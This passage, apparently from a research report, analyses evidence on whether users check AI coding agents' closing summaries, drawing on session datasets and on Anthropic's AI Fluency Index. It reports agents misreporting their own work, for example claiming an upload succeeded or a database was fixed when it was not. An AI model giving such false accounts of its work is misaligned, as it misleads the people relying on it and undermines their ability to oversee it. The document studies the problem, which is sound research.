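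The main limitation of data on approvals and interruptions is that both happen before the agent writes its closing message. A user who approves every action automatically might still test the result thoroughly, but these logs don't record testing done in another window. A user who approves each command by hand might still believe whatever the summary claims.

### What complaints reveal and what they omit

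Recorded conversations give more direct evidence of whether users check the agent's closing message, because users sometimes reply that it is wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did, and kept 16,118 episodes. In 22.6 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming that an upload had succeeded when the next message showed that it had not.

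Most of the conversations don't show how the problem ended. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in 1,504 episodes of all kinds, not only those about false reports.

| How the problem was resolved | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fixed it after the user objected | 1,376 | 91.5% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 5.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 45 | 3.0% |

Users seldom made the repair themselves, but they usually had to point out that one was needed. The 5.5 per cent figure is probably too low, because Tang and colleagues counted a takeover only when the developer mentioned it in the conversation. They would have missed developers who undid the change without saying so and carried on.

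Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if a user objected to it, so their data leave out any error an agent fixed on its own before anyone complained. This makes user objections look almost indispensable, and it means the table doesn't show that agents catch only 3 per cent of their mistakes.

It also leaves out every false claim that the user believed. Suppose agents make 1,000 claims of success and users complain about 30. Those complaints could mean that 50 claims were false and users caught 60 per cent of them, or that 200 were false and users caught 15 per cent. A fall in complaints is just as ambiguous, since agents may be making fewer false claims or users may have stopped checking.

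Users more easily discover false claims that lead to obvious failures, so the ones they discover are not typical. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that said it had fixed a database so that the necessary tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Anyone who used the program would have discovered that failure. But an agent's false statement that it had tested an unusual case might not cause trouble for months, and by then the user may not connect the trouble with the report.

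Comparing complaints with a random sample of reports gives a rough idea of how many unfaithful reports are missing from the complaints. Yang and colleagues began their study of SWE-chat with 1,221 annotated complaints about misreporting, taken from Tang and colleagues' work. If each complaint came from a different one of the 5,785 SWE-chat sessions, users visibly objected to a report in 21 per cent of sessions. Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random, took at most one report from each, and found 162 unfaithful reports, so at least 32 per cent of those sessions contained one.

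On these figures, users objected in at most about two thirds of the sessions with an unfaithful report. The true share is probably lower, because some sessions contain several complaints and a session's other reports might also be unfaithful. However, the language model may have missed some complaints, and Yang and colleagues applied a stricter standard than most users would. A developer may notice a small overstatement but not bother to object. The comparison suggests that users don't visibly object to many unfaithful reports, but it can't show how many of those reports they believed.

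Complaints are even weaker evidence of how often users check. A user who checks a true report has no reason to complain, and most success reports are probably true. Complaints therefore miss most of the checks users make and most of the ones they skip.

### People who are not developers

Developers can read code and run tests, and their tools keep records. The closest evidence about a wider public is Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index*, which covers 9,830 ordinary conversations with the chat assistant on Claude.ai. Users refined their requests in 85.7 per cent of these conversations, but questioned faulty reasoning in 15.8 per cent and checked important facts or claims in 8.7 per cent.

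The 8.7 per cent figure understates how often people check claims that matter. Many of the conversations counted contain nothing worth checking, such as a request for a birthday poem, and someone who looks up a fact in a search engine without mentioning it leaves no sign of the check in the conversation.

A comparison within the same study is more relevant to agents. Anthropic found that when Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished item such as a document or a small program, users gave more detailed instructions but evaluated the result less. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common than in other conversations, and users were less likely to question the reasoning or point out missing context. This may be because a finished product looks as if it needs no checking. But users can often test a small program by using it, and the conversation would not show those tests.

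How often people open cited sources is another possible proxy for how often they check summaries. In the Theta experiment, 189 of 308 participants never clicked on a link, although the links were directly below the answers. Opening a source is more like checking a summary than asking the AI a follow-up question is, because it is an attempt to find evidence outside the answer.

People could open sources more or less often than they check an agent's work, because the two tasks differ. A reader can open a page without comparing it with the answer, and one who already knows the answer has no need to open it. Participants in an experiment also lose little by being wrong, so an airline customer waiting for a refund may be much more willing to check. But opening a link takes one click, while confirming a refund may mean waiting several days for a bank statement.
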